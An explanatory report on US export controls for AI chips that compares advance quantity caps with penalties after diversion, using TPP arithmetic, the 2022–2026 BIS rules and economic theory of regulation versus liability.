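# Controlling AI chip exports: limits on quantity in advance or penalties after diversion

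## How AI chips are sold abroad, and how they are diverted

Export controls on artificial intelligence (AI) chips are government restrictions on foreign sales of the processors used to train and run AI systems. The United States has applied such controls since October 2022, mainly to keep advanced computing power from China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues the export licenses and enforces the rules. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS's most recent major rule, justifies the controls on the grounds that a rival state with enough computing power could train AI models that help it develop weapons, spy through computer networks or spread disinformation.

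AI chips can reach China even when direct sales there are banned. A company in Singapore or Brazil may buy them lawfully, and they may then be shipped on to China. Governments can respond in two broad ways. They can cap in advance how much computing power intermediate countries and buyers receive, or they can allow the trade and punish the firms or countries responsible after chips are diverted. How well either approach works depends on practical facts about the trade, starting with how officials measure a chip.

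### What an AI chip is, and how US rules measure it

In export control, an AI chip is a data-center processor powerful enough to fall under the US controls on advanced computing. The usual reference point is the H100, which the American company Nvidia released in 2022. The H200 followed in 2024. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, describes it as essentially the same chip with more and faster memory, and puts both chips at almost ten times the performance thresholds in the US controls.

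BIS expresses that performance as total processing performance, or TPP. The National Law Review (2026) puts the formula in words, which amount to this:

TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulate operations per second (in trillions) × bit length of the operation

A multiply-accumulate is one multiplication followed by one addition, the step that neural networks repeat most often. It counts as two operations, which is why it is doubled. The bit length is the number of bits used to represent each number in the calculation.

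*H100*, a specification page for the University of Tübingen's computing cluster, lists the H100 chip's peak speed as 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips part of the arithmetic. Without it, the rate is half as high, 1,979 trillion. Manufacturers count each multiply-accumulate as two operations, so the chip's TPP is simply this rate times the bit length: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. With 16-bit numbers the chip runs at half the speed, but the bit length doubles, so the score is the same.

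Officials can add up TPP across a shipment, a data center or a country. A limit on the number of chips would be easy to get around, because a buyer could use it all on the most powerful model on sale. The National Law Review lists approximate TPP values for current hardware. Dividing each value by 15,832 converts it into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power.

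| Hardware | Approximate TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 1 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 1.3 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 2.3 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 3.4 |
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 (rack of 72 B200s) | 2,592,000 | 164 |

A thousand B300s thus use up as much of a limit as 3,400 H100s. The thresholds in the legal texts are in TPP, and H100-equivalents mainly make those figures easier to understand. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 let a buyer have 26,900,000 TPP a year without a license. The White House described this as roughly 1,700 advanced chips, which matches the result of dividing the limit by the TPP of one H100.

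TPP does not account for memory. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, but the Institute for Progress rates it as the better chip for inference (running a finished model) because of its memory. Any limit set in TPP counts the two chips equally, so a buyer who mostly wants to run models will get more out of the same allowance by choosing the H200.

### From the designer to the foreign data center

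An H100 passes through several companies before it reaches a data center in, for example, Malaysia. Nvidia designs it in the United States, and TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs), fabricates the processor. TSMC or a packaging company then joins the processor to its memory and tests the result. A server builder installs the finished chips in machines, such as a Supermicro model that holds eight H100s (Grunewald and Aird, *AI chip smuggling into China*, 2023). Some buyers order these servers directly from the builder or Nvidia, while others go through a distributor. Direct orders can be much larger, but the seller vets the buyer more strictly, according to Grunewald and Aird. The data center's operator then uses the computing power or rents it out.

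Under the foreign direct product rule, US export controls cover a chip made at a foreign foundry, even if it never enters the United States, when its maker relied on certain US technology or software, or on a plant with major components derived from them. For advanced computing chips, the rule applies to every destination, and BIS kept that scope in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule's reach extends to other parts of the industry as well. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that in June 2026 BIS imposed a penalty of about $36 million on the German company Bosch over sensors and software that its subsidiaries had produced in Germany. The plants contained equipment derived from US technology, and Bosch knew that the Chinese company Huawei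 or its affiliates would be the end users.

US rules cover two further kinds of movement after the chip has left the foundry. A re-export is a shipment from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of user or use within a foreign country, so the Malaysian operator would need to follow US rules if it sold the server to another firm in Malaysia. In February 2026 the equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million over unlicensed re-exports from South Korea. Its compliance staff had wrongly treated machines assembled there as foreign-made, according to Miller & Chevalier.

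Whether a seller needs a license depends on the buyer's nationality as well as its location. Since November 2023, a seller has needed a license to supply AI chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or one of the 22 countries under a US arms embargo, which include China (together, the "restricted countries"). BIS confirmed in May 2026 guidance that the requirement applies wherever a subsidiary of such a company is located (Crowell & Moring, 2026). A seller therefore needs a license to supply a Chinese company's Malaysian branch, just as it would to supply the head office. Until November 2026, a Malaysian-owned company could generally buy without a license.

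Several firms along the chain must check whom they are dealing with, and the foundry's duty is the most formal. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), notes that chips made by TSMC had reached Huawei and describes how Chinese firms can hide behind shell companies and intermediary designers. Before the foundry due diligence rule of January 2025, foundries relied largely on what the designer told them about a chip's performance. Under the rule, they must obtain attestations from designers or packagers that BIS has approved or that meet its criteria. Further along the chain, the seller of a server must look into the buyer and the intended use.

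These checks weaken as chips move further from the exporter. CSIS observes that exporters generally cannot see whether a customer passes the chips on. Diversion takes place in these later transfers, which US jurisdiction covers through to the last owner but the seller often does not know about.

### Moving the chip and renting its computing power

Diversion is the movement of a controlled chip to an unauthorized user or country after a sale that looked lawful. Generally, either a buyer in a third country conceals who will receive the chips, or a buyer who was honest at the time of sale later resells them. The export papers are in order when the chip leaves the seller, and the breach occurs later, when the chip is moved on, usually outside the United States and where the seller can't observe it.

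Renting lets a company in China use a chip without moving it. The company opens an account with a data center in, say, Indonesia and sends its work over the network. An official who visited for an end-use check, which confirms that exported goods are at their declared location, would find every server in place. To learn that a restricted company was using the computing power, the official would have to examine customer accounts and find out who owns the customers. Renting is also easier to reverse, because an operator can close an account in an afternoon, whereas the United States is unlikely to recover a chip that has entered China.

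The National Law Review reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became top ten importers of advanced US chips as BIS tightened its controls in the early 2020s. It attributes much of this to data centers built to serve Chinese customers remotely, and says some chips were probably also physically diverted. Import totals alone cannot distinguish remote use from diversion, or either from ordinary local demand.

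Whether renting was lawful before November 2026 is disputed. BIS had earlier advised that a provider of computing capacity ships nothing to the user, so the export rules did not cover the service. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give it power over such services, apparently because it believed it lacked that power. Congress has not passed the bill. BIS changed its position in November 2026. The 2023 rule had required a license for chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in a restricted country, and BIS now maintains that those words always covered a restricted company that bought the chips indirectly or used more than half of a data center's computing power. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that BIS has told companies that breached the requirement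 under this reading to disclose the breach voluntarily.

The wording allows that reading. But the earlier guidance and the search for a new statute make it hard to believe that BIS, or anyone else, had settled on it at the time, and Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past deployments "contestable". The dispute matters especially for penalties, because an operator accused over rentals in 2024 can answer that the agency's own published advice supported the opposite reading. The text is much clearer for rentals from November 2026 onward, although WilmerHale doubts that BIS has statutory authority for every part of it.

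### Two instruments and the rules that lie between them

A quantity limit, or cap, is set before shipment and restricts how much computing power a country, company or buyer may receive. It applies regardless of intent, so once the allowance is used up, neither an honest hospital nor a smuggler's front company can receive more. To run a cap, an agency needs a unit of measurement and a reliable running count, but it does not need to know which buyers would cheat.

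An ex post penalty is a fine, prosecution, loss of trading rights or trade restriction that a government imposes after it has found diversion. Honest buyers may purchase as many chips as they like. Others are deterred by the punishment they expect if caught, so the penalty's effect depends on whether the government can detect diversion, prove who was responsible, and reach a culprit who is able to pay.

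Most of the rules exporters face are neither purely limits on quantity nor purely penalties after diversion. A license requirement applies before shipment, as a cap does, but it limits quantity only if the agency rations its approvals. If the agency approved every sound application, exporters would face delay and paperwork, but the total would be unlimited. The requirement also makes punishment easier, because prosecutors can charge an exporter who shipped without a required license even if they haven't traced the chips to their final user.

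Due diligence is closer to penalties after diversion than to limits in advance, because the seller has to make inquiries before the sale but BIS normally judges them only after something has gone wrong. In July 2025 BIS acted against Cadence Design Systems, a maker of chip-design software, over sales that no official had reviewed beforehand. BIS said the company had "reason to know" that one customer was an alias of China's National University of Defense Technology. The university was on the Entity List, the US list of foreign parties to which exports need a license. Cadence admitted 61 violations and faced combined penalties and forfeitures of $140 million, according to Miller & Chevalier.

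BIS can make a due-diligence duty work more like prior control by attaching a presumption to it. Under the foundry rule, officials presume that certain advanced chips are controlled until an acceptable attestation shows otherwise, so a foundry without the attestation has to apply for a license or keep the chips. The rule of November 2026 works in a similar way for data centers. If an operator will not provide enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of the forbidden use, unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping. A careful seller will treat that presumption as a bar on the sale, but a careless or dishonest one can still ship, and enforcement then depends on whether BIS finds out.

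### The rules from October 2022 to November 2026

US policy has moved between these instruments several times in four years.

- October 2022: In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the agency placed new controls on advanced computing chips and on computers containing them. Nvidia then designed versions with slower chip-to-chip links, the A800 and H800, for the Chinese market.
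- October 2023: BIS revised the controls in a second rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). From November 17 the license requirement followed the location of the buyer's headquarters.
- January 2025: On January 15 the Bureau of Industry and Security published the AI Diffusion Rule, with a worldwide license requirement and country caps of about 50,000 H100-equivalents for most states. The foundry due diligence rule came out a day later.
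- May 2025: On May 13 BIS announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. The foundry rule and the older requirement based on headquarters stayed in force.
- January 2026: With the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the agency stopped presuming denial for certain chips bound for China and began to review applications case by case, provided that exporters met conditions on security, testing and production.
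- November 2026: The Remote Access Rule took effect on November 19. A license is now necessary to supply data centers that give restricted companies access to more than 12,000,000 TPP, and for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a raised risk of diversion. The same rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule.

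## What economic theory says about rules in advance and liability afterwards

Economists have long studied the choice between rules in advance and penalties afterwards, mostly for accidents and pollution. They call a rule that applies before harm occurs "ex ante regulation", and the duty to pay for harm afterwards "ex post liability". A cap on chip shipments is a form of ex ante regulation. A fine for diversion resembles liability, except that the offender pays the government instead of a victim.

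### Shavell's four determinants

The legal economist Steven Shavell gave the best-known account of the choice between rules in advance and liability afterwards in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984). He identified four factors on which the choice depends.

- Who knows the risk better. A firm usually knows more than an official about its own activities, and liability leaves the choice of precautions to the firm. Where officials know more, a rule has the advantage.
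- Whether the party that causes the harm can pay for it. A firm has no financial reason to worry about losses larger than everything it owns.
- Whether that party may escape suit. Victims may not notice the harm, or may be unable to trace it to its source.
- What each system costs to run. An agency has to write rules and check compliance whether or not anything goes wrong, while courts have work to do only after harm has occurred.

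Shavell found existing practice broadly sensible by these tests. Liability mainly governs typical accidents, while direct rules constrain serious hazards to health and the environment.

In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell put everything except administrative cost into a mathematical model. A firm spends x on care, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. If an accident would do harm h, the best level of care for society is the one that minimizes

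x + p(x) × h

A firm that faces only liability minimizes a different sum:

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here q is the probability that someone sues after an accident, h is the harm, y is the value of the firm's assets, and min(h, y) is the smaller of h and y. If the chance of a suit is 50 percent and the firm's assets are worth 40 percent of the harm, the firm takes care as if the harm were a fifth of its true size.

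Regulation in the model has a different defect, because the regulator cannot observe how much harm each firm might do and has to set one standard for all of them. That standard suits a firm of average risk, so safer firms spend too much on care and more dangerous firms spend too little.

Liability alone is best if every firm can pay damages in full and is sure to be sued. If the chance of suit or the firms' assets are very low, liability adds nothing and officials must rely on the rule alone. Shavell found that between these extremes the two work best together, with the rule set at a lower standard than officials would choose without liability. Officials can lower the standard because liability still pushes the more dangerous firms above it, and doing so saves the safer firms some needless expense.

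### Weitzman's formula

In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman considered a planner who wants some good, such as clean air, from producers whose costs the planner does not know exactly. The planner can order a quantity, or can set a price, such as a pollution tax, and let the producers decide how much of the good to supply.

With full knowledge, either method would give the same result. Under uncertainty, both miss the ideal. An ordered quantity stays the same even if it proves unexpectedly expensive, whereas producers facing a price adjust to their costs, which leaves the total uncertain. Weitzman's measure of the advantage of prices over quantities, Δ, comes to

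Δ ≈ σ² × (B″ + C″) / (2 × C″²)

B″ is the slope of the marginal benefit curve, or how quickly the value of one more unit changes as the amount grows. It is negative because each additional unit is worth less than the last. C″ is the slope of the marginal cost curve, which is positive. σ² is the planner's mean squared error about marginal cost. Δ favors a price when it is positive and a quantity when it is negative, so the choice depends on which curve is steeper.

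To illustrate the formula with an invented example, suppose the good is chips that dealers refrain from diverting, counted in thousands. The cost to dealers of holding back one more chip, mostly lost profit, rises by $2,000 for every thousand chips held back, so C″ is 2 in thousands of dollars. Officials typically misjudge this cost by $4,000, so σ² is 4², or 16.

- If the security benefit of holding back one more chip falls by $1,000 per thousand chips, B″ is −1 and Δ = 16 × 1 / 8 = 2. A price does better by $2 million.
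- If it falls by $6,000 per thousand chips, B″ is −6 and Δ = 16 × (−4) / 8 = −8. A quantity order does better by $8 million.

For example, if holding back each chip costs $4,000 more than officials expected, dealers facing a fixed price will hold back 2,000 fewer chips, while a fixed order allows no change. With the flatter benefit curve, the ideal response is to hold back about 1,300 fewer, so the price comes closer to it. With the steeper curve, the ideal is only 500 fewer, so the order comes closer.

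Weitzman thought caution often favors quantities, because a badly chosen price can do enormous damage when benefits are sharply curved or marginal costs are nearly flat. One of his examples of sharp curvature is the level of defense that just neutralizes an opponent's offense. The case for prices strengthens as the number of producers with independent costs grows, because a price leads those with lower costs to produce more. In the example with the steeper benefit curve, the two methods perform equally well with three such producers, and the price performs better with four.

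Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, found that when several governments act at once, each should still compare the slopes of its own marginal benefit and marginal cost, provided that their uncertainties are independent.

### What a penalty and a cap each act on

An expected penalty works like a price on diversion. A dealer who considers both the chance and the severity of punishment adds the expected penalty to the cost of diverting a chip, and goes ahead only if the sale would still be profitable. In *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) similarly compared liability for accidents to a price control and advance rules to quantity controls.

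Penalties for diversion are only partly like a tax. A tax has a published rate, but dealers have to guess how likely officials are to catch them. US law also forbids diversion outright rather than permitting it for a fee. A penalty acts as a price per chip only if it grows with the number of chips diverted. A dealer who expects the same sentence for diverting 1,000 chips as for 100 has little reason to stop at 100.

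Caps fit Weitzman's framework less well. His planner directly sets the quantity he cares about, which here would be the number of chips diverted. A cap limits total shipments, both honest and dishonest, so its effect on diversion depends on which buyers get the chips. Suppose buyers in a country want 100,000 chips a year, 10,000 of them for resale to China, and a cap allows 50,000. If every buyer receives half its order, diversion falls to 5,000. But if the smugglers outbid everyone else, they still get 10,000, and honest buyers get 40,000 of the 90,000 they wanted.

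The limit guarantees only that no more than 50,000 chips can leave the country for China. That guarantee is useful if officials fear that most of the country's imports are destined for China, but it is of little use if smugglers account for a small share, because the government would then have to cut off nearly all honest buyers before the limit was certain to reduce diversion.

Even without this complication, Weitzman's test gives no clear answer for chips, because the shape of the benefit curve is uncertain. If China needs a minimum amount of computing power to train a dangerous model and is close to having it, a small overrun matters a great deal, which favors a firm ceiling. If China already has a large stock, each further thousand diverted chips may add about the same harm, making the curve nearly flat and favoring penalties.

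Two of Weitzman's refinements favor ceilings, though. He showed that quantities gain an advantage when costs and benefits rise together. They are likely to do so here, because an advance in AI can raise both the profit from diverting a chip and the harm the chip can do. Under a fixed penalty, diversion would then increase just as it became more harmful, while a ceiling on shipments would stay the same. Prices gain an advantage when there are many producers, but that advantage is smaller for chips because every dealer's profits depend on the same worldwide demand.

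### Rules that are easier to enforce

Weitzman left enforcement out of his formula but said in a note that it may matter in practice. For example, it is hard to measure how much pollution seeps from an open-pit mine, but much easier to check whether the mine has installed the required equipment.

Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) center their argument in *A Reason for Quantity Regulation* on enforcement. One of their examples is a ban on Sunday liquor sales. A tax on those sales would let the people who most want to buy do so, but shops could record Sunday sales as Saturday ones, and inspectors would have to work hard to prove it. Under a ban, an inspector only has to drive past to see whether a shop is open, and any neighbor can report one that is.

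In one model, an enforcer gains A from convicting an offender. A breach of a quantity limit costs nothing to find and c to prove, while an unpaid tax costs K to find and c to prove. If A is 10, c is 4 and K is 8, the enforcer will pursue breaches of the limit, which cost 4, but not unpaid taxes, which cost 12. The limit then does more good than the tax, even though it is cruder, because nobody collects the tax. If K fell to 5, pursuing an unpaid tax would cost 9, so the enforcer would do that as well. The tax would then be the better policy because it would let the most valuable activity continue.

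Chip controls similarly differ in how easy their violations are to find. Officials can find shipments above a cap by adding up export records, provided that exporters report truthfully. To find a diverted chip, they have to learn what happened in a foreign warehouse. But a ban on Sunday sales forbids the act the government wants to stop, while a cap does not, because a smuggler can buy chips within the cap and send all of them to China. The argument therefore supports other rules whose violations are easy to detect, such as a license requirement or a duty to report where chips are, at least as well as it supports caps.

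A tight limit can make enforcement harder. Berg and Kim (2015), in *Quantity Restrictions with Imperfect Enforcement in an Overused Commons*, modeled a shared resource that people overuse and found that a stricter limit can make the overuse worse. More people break the stricter limit, so each offender is less likely to attract an enforcer's attention, which tempts others to break it too. Similarly, a cap on chips far below ordinary demand could lead firms that want computing power for their own use to evade it. BIS would then have to pick out the shipments bound for China from among many less harmful violations.

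### Using both together

A firm may not know what standard of care a court will apply. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990) argued that this uncertainty is a reason to combine advance rules with liability, even when firms can pay for the harm they cause and are always sued for it.

When a firm is unsure what standard of care a court will apply, extra care benefits it in two ways: it reduces the expected cost of accidents, and it makes a court less likely to find the firm negligent. If the firm is only slightly unsure of the standard, a little more care can free it from liability almost entirely, so it takes too much. If it is very unsure, a little more care barely improves its chances in court, so it may take too little. A minimum standard helps when firms would take too little care, but makes the problem worse when they would take too much. Kolstad and colleagues concluded that where a minimum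 standard helps, officials should set it below the socially best level of care, because liability will induce firms to take the rest. In a comment on their paper, Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) found that the argument needs one further, mild assumption.

Chip exporters face this kind of uncertainty because they cannot be sure beforehand which warning signs BIS will treat as "reason to know" of a forbidden user. BIS added to the uncertainty in November 2026, when it reinterpreted a 2023 rule. The model's minimum standard most closely resembles a required check on buyers, such as the attestations under the foundry rule. A cap is a weaker match, because it limits how much a seller may ship without setting how carefully the seller must choose its customers.

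Uncertain liability can also put firms off lawful business. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (2009), Schwartzstein and Shleifer argued that courts' mistakes discourage socially useful activity, and that governments can reduce this loss by gathering information about risks and setting safety standards in advance. Compliance would rule out liability in some cases and reduce the penalty in others, so a chip exporter that had followed an approved procedure would have less to fear if a customer later deceived it.

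### Shavell's determinants applied to AI chips

Exporters tend to know more about their buyers than regulators do, which favors penalties. A server builder knows who is paying, where the machines are going and whether the order makes sense for the customer's business, while BIS often sees only the paperwork. To set a sensible cap, officials would also need to know how many chips a country's honest buyers will want, which the buyers themselves find hard to forecast. The exporters' advantage shrinks after the first sale, when they lose track of the chips.

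The government probably knows more than sellers about the harm from diverted chips, for instance from intelligence on Chinese weapons programs. In an extension of Shavell's model, knowledge that only the regulator has can strengthen the case for regulation, particularly if firms underestimate the danger. But with chips, the government can use the same knowledge to set its fines, so this is a weak argument for caps.

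The case for caps is stronger when the likely offender is a small intermediary. A trading company set up for one deal may be judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay the penalty it owes, and helping a rival's weapons program could do more harm than any company could pay for. This argument applies less to large chip designers and server builders, which can pay heavy fines and have a business to protect.

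The chance of escape is probably the most important of the four for chips, and it favors caps too. Both parties to a diversion conceal it, and no individual victim notices a loss and sues. Shavell observed that people often cannot trace environmental harm to its source, and tracing a Chinese model's abilities to a particular shipment of chips would be harder still. But a cap does not make up for poor detection if smugglers can easily get what they want within the allowance.

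Administrative cost could favor either caps or penalties. Penalties require BIS to act only when something looks wrong, while a cap requires it to count all shipments and deal with honest buyers who want more. But only a few companies design the most powerful chips, and a single order can contain thousands of them, so counting may be simpler than for an ordinary good. Investigations can also be expensive, because much of the evidence is in other countries.

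Penalties suit chip sales by large, established sellers, while the case for caps is strongest where chips pass through intermediaries that BIS can neither observe nor collect penalties from.

### Scarcity rents and the incentive to evade

Many economists object to quantity limits because scarcity makes evasion profitable. When a restriction makes a good scarce, buyers will pay more for it, and the extra amount is called a scarcity rent. The larger this rent, the more smugglers can spend on shell companies, false papers and bribes and still make a profit. China's export quotas on rare earths created such a rent by opening a gap between prices at home and abroad.

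For AI chips, the embargo on the final buyer already creates such a rent. Chinese companies can lawfully buy only what BIS licenses, so they will pay a premium for other chips whether or not Malaysia or Brazil has a cap. Penalties for diversion depend on the same embargo, since there would be no diversion to punish if China could buy freely. When penalties work, they also raise the premium, because fewer chips get through. The United States could shrink the rent by letting China buy unlimited chips and taxing the sales, but that would defeat the purpose of the controls.

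A cap on chip exports to an intermediary country adds a second rent inside that country. Suppose a chip sells for $30,000 on the world market and $50,000 in China. Without a cap, a smuggler makes $20,000 on each chip before expenses. If a cap raises the local price to $36,000, the smuggler gains only $14,000 by sending the chip to China instead of selling it locally. This makes diversion from that country less attractive, but smugglers may move to another country where chips are still cheap.

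The cap also lets anyone who can bring in chips above it make $6,000 on each, so even local firms with no interest in supplying China have a reason to misstate their ownership or split their orders among several companies. Glaeser and Shleifer accept that crude limits invite such maneuvers. When Mexico restricted its banks' borrowing abroad, for example, the banks borrowed anyway through elaborate swap contracts with Western partners. But Glaeser and Shleifer argue that taxes and liability can have even worse results where enforcement is poor.

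How much the smuggler's profit falls also depends on whether buyers may resell their chips locally. If they may not, and sellers ration chips at the list price instead of raising it, a smuggler who obtains an allocation gives up no lawful local sale by diverting the chips and still makes the full $20,000.

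## How country caps were meant to work under the AI Diffusion Rule

Small intermediaries are the hardest firms to punish, and they can set up in almost any country. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the US government's most complete attempt to deal with them by limiting quantities. It capped AI chip exports to roughly 120 countries, by the count in Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025), and exempted small orders and buyers that BIS had approved in advance.

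The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had two aims for the rule. The first was to keep Chinese companies from obtaining chips through other countries. *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cites reports that they had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. The second was to keep the largest clusters, groups of linked chips big enough to train the most advanced AI models, in countries where BIS saw little risk. The second aim has little to do with smuggling, but it shaped several of the rule's numbers and explains some of the gaps that smugglers could have used.

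### Three groups of countries

The rule required a license to send AI chips to any country, but relaxed that requirement to different degrees for different destinations.

The most trusted group was the United States and 18 allies. Twelve were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Spain, Italy, Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. The other six were Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. BIS chose governments that had taken steps against diversion and whose companies it expected to use AI in ways that suited American interests. A company based in one of these countries could generally buy chips for use there without a license. It had to certify, among other things, that it would not pass the chips to companies from outside the group without permission. If the buyer was receiving a total of 253,000,000 TPP or more (about 16,000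 H100s), the exporter also had to send the certificate to BIS.

BIS kept its existing policy of presuming that it would refuse licenses for the restricted countries. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes the middle group as every country on neither of these lists. TrendForce, a market research firm, names India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland, Saudi Arabia and Yemen among the members of this very mixed group. BIS gave each country in the group the same allocation, so India's cap was no higher than Yemen's.

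A buyer's status depended on its ownership as well as its location, as it had under the older license requirement. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (2025) gives the example of Volvo, a Swedish carmaker that would count as Chinese because the Chinese company Geely owns most of it. The new rule extended this treatment to companies from the middle group of countries, so an Indian company with a data center in Germany could not use the exemption open to German companies.

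### One country's allocation, worked by hand

Each country in the middle group had an allocation of 790,000,000 TPP for 2025 to 2027 combined. Dividing that by the H100's 15,832 TPP gives about 49,900 chips, in line with the figure of 49,901 that TrendForce reports from CSIS. BIS seems to have started from 50,000 chips and converted to TPP, since its other large limits are also very close to round numbers of H100s.

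Under the regulation, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), BIS was to add up the TPP it had licensed to each country since the start of 2025, ignoring chips that had arrived earlier. It would presume approval until the total reached the country's allocation, and after that its policy would be to deny applications. Applicants had to attach a purchase order, and BIS would generally license no more than the order specified. Licenses normally lapsed after a year. These conditions made it harder for a company to reserve part of the allocation for chips it might never buy.

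Suppose that three Brazilian buyers apply for licenses in turn:

- A telecoms company orders 10,000 H100s: 10,000 × 15,832 = 158,320,000 TPP.
- A group of universities orders 2,000 H200s: 2,000 × 15,832 = 31,664,000 TPP.
- A cloud company orders 8,000 B200s: 8,000 × 36,000 = 288,000,000 TPP.

Together they use 477,984,000 TPP, which leaves 312,016,000. A bank then applies for 6,000 B300s, which would need 324,000,000 TPP at 54,000 each, so it can expect approval for at most 5,778 of them. Brazil has now used up its allocation on fewer than 26,000 chips. The next company that needs a license will probably not get one before 2028, however good its reasons, because the regulation did not divide a country's allocation among buyers or reserve any for late applicants.

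The same division gives the size of the rule's other limits. The B200 and B300 columns show how many newer chips each limit would have allowed.

| Limit | TPP | H100s | B200s | B300s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 | 750 | 500 |
| Country allocation, 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 | 49,900 | 21,900 | 14,600 |
| Country allocation with an agreement, at most | 1,580,000,000 | 99,800 | 43,900 | 29,300 |
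| Validated company in one country, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 | 17,600 | 11,700 |
| Validated company in one country, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 319,900 | 140,700 | 93,800 |

These results match the rounded figures of 1,700, 50,000, 100,000 and 320,000 chips in the Tom's Hardware article *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*.

TrendForce also relays a warning from CSIS that the caps might in effect shrink as hardware improved. A country that bought only B300s would get fewer than a third as many chips as one that bought only H100s, but the same computing power as measured in TPP. The rule counts in TPP so that a cap allows the same computing power whichever chips a country buys.

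A fixed allocation shrinks relative to what the leading AI companies use. BIS expected training clusters to keep growing, so it scheduled an eightfold increase in the allowance for validated companies between early 2025 and 2027, but it kept the country allocation the same. A country's whole allocation was at first a quarter larger than one validated company's allowance, but by 2027 it would have been less than a sixth the size of that allowance.

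### Larger allowances for approved buyers and governments

Companies could avoid the country cap by becoming validated end users, which required them to accept security conditions and inspection of their records. BIS created one version of this status for companies based in the most trusted countries and another for companies based elsewhere.

Companies from the trusted group could apply for universal status, which covered data centers anywhere outside the restricted countries. BIS limited where these companies could put their computing power instead of how much they could own. They had to keep at least 75 percent of it inside the trusted group and could place no more than 7 percent in any single country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s could therefore have installed 70,000 in Brazil,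 more than the 49,900 that Brazil's unapproved buyers had to share.

National status was open to companies from any country outside the restricted group, but each approval covered only one country. The guidelines made approval depend on an arrangement between the company's own government and the United States. An approved company could have up to 40,000 H100-equivalents in the country in early 2025, 100,000 by the end of that year and 320,000 in 2027. BIS set these limits about 12 months behind the cluster sizes it thought developers would need for the most advanced models.

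The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) confirmed that chips for validated companies would not count against the country allocation. Several such companies could operate in the same country, each with its own allowance. Three companies with national status could together have held 960,000 H100-equivalents in 2027, about 19 times the country cap. The name "country cap" is misleading because the limit applied only to chips that unvalidated buyers obtained under license.

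A government could also negotiate a larger allocation by giving assurances that it would protect the chips. BIS could then raise the allocation by up to 100 percent, to the equivalent of about 99,800 H100s, but the regulation did not guarantee the doubling to every government that signed. When BIS published the rule, its list of qualifying countries was empty.

### What a ceiling guarantees

A cap guarantees only a limit on the number of diverted chips, since smugglers cannot divert more than sellers have shipped. That number can fall even as the diverted share rises. Suppose smugglers divert 10 percent of the chips in a country that imports its full cap of 50,000, and 4 percent in a country that imports 300,000 without a cap. The capped country has the higher diversion rate, but 5,000 of its chips are diverted, compared with 12,000 from the uncapped country. China's computing power depends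 on the number of chips that arrive, so the capped country does less harm by that measure. The uncapped country would have to cut its diversion rate to about 1.7 percent to do as well.

Honest buyers receive 45,000 chips under the cap instead of 288,000. In this example, they go without about 35 chips for every one the cap keeps from being diverted. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a few thousand more chips would do in China.

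Both percentages are invented, and the comparison assumes that a cap reduces the number of chips smugglers obtain. If smugglers outbid other buyers or apply first, they could still get all 12,000 chips, which would be 24 percent of the capped country's supply.

The assurance is even weaker for the world as a whole. With about 120 countries in the middle group, the allocations add up to nearly 6 million H100-equivalents. Most of these countries would never have used their full share, but if one country's allocation ran out, a smuggler could have turned to another's. To catch this, BIS would have needed to notice that an order was unusual for its destination, such as 10,000 chips for a country with hardly any data centers. It could do that by reviewing license applications, with or without a cap.

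BIS also left it unclear how to count chips toward a country's allocation. In the preamble explaining the rule, it said that chips lost to damage, failure, relocation or resale would stop counting. This is sensible for an honest operator replacing broken chips, but a smuggler could report 5,000 diverted chips as failed and make room for 5,000 more, so that the country received more than 49,900 over three years. Only the counting method in the regulation gives a reliable ceiling, because it adds up the chips BIS has licensed for a country and makes no such subtraction.

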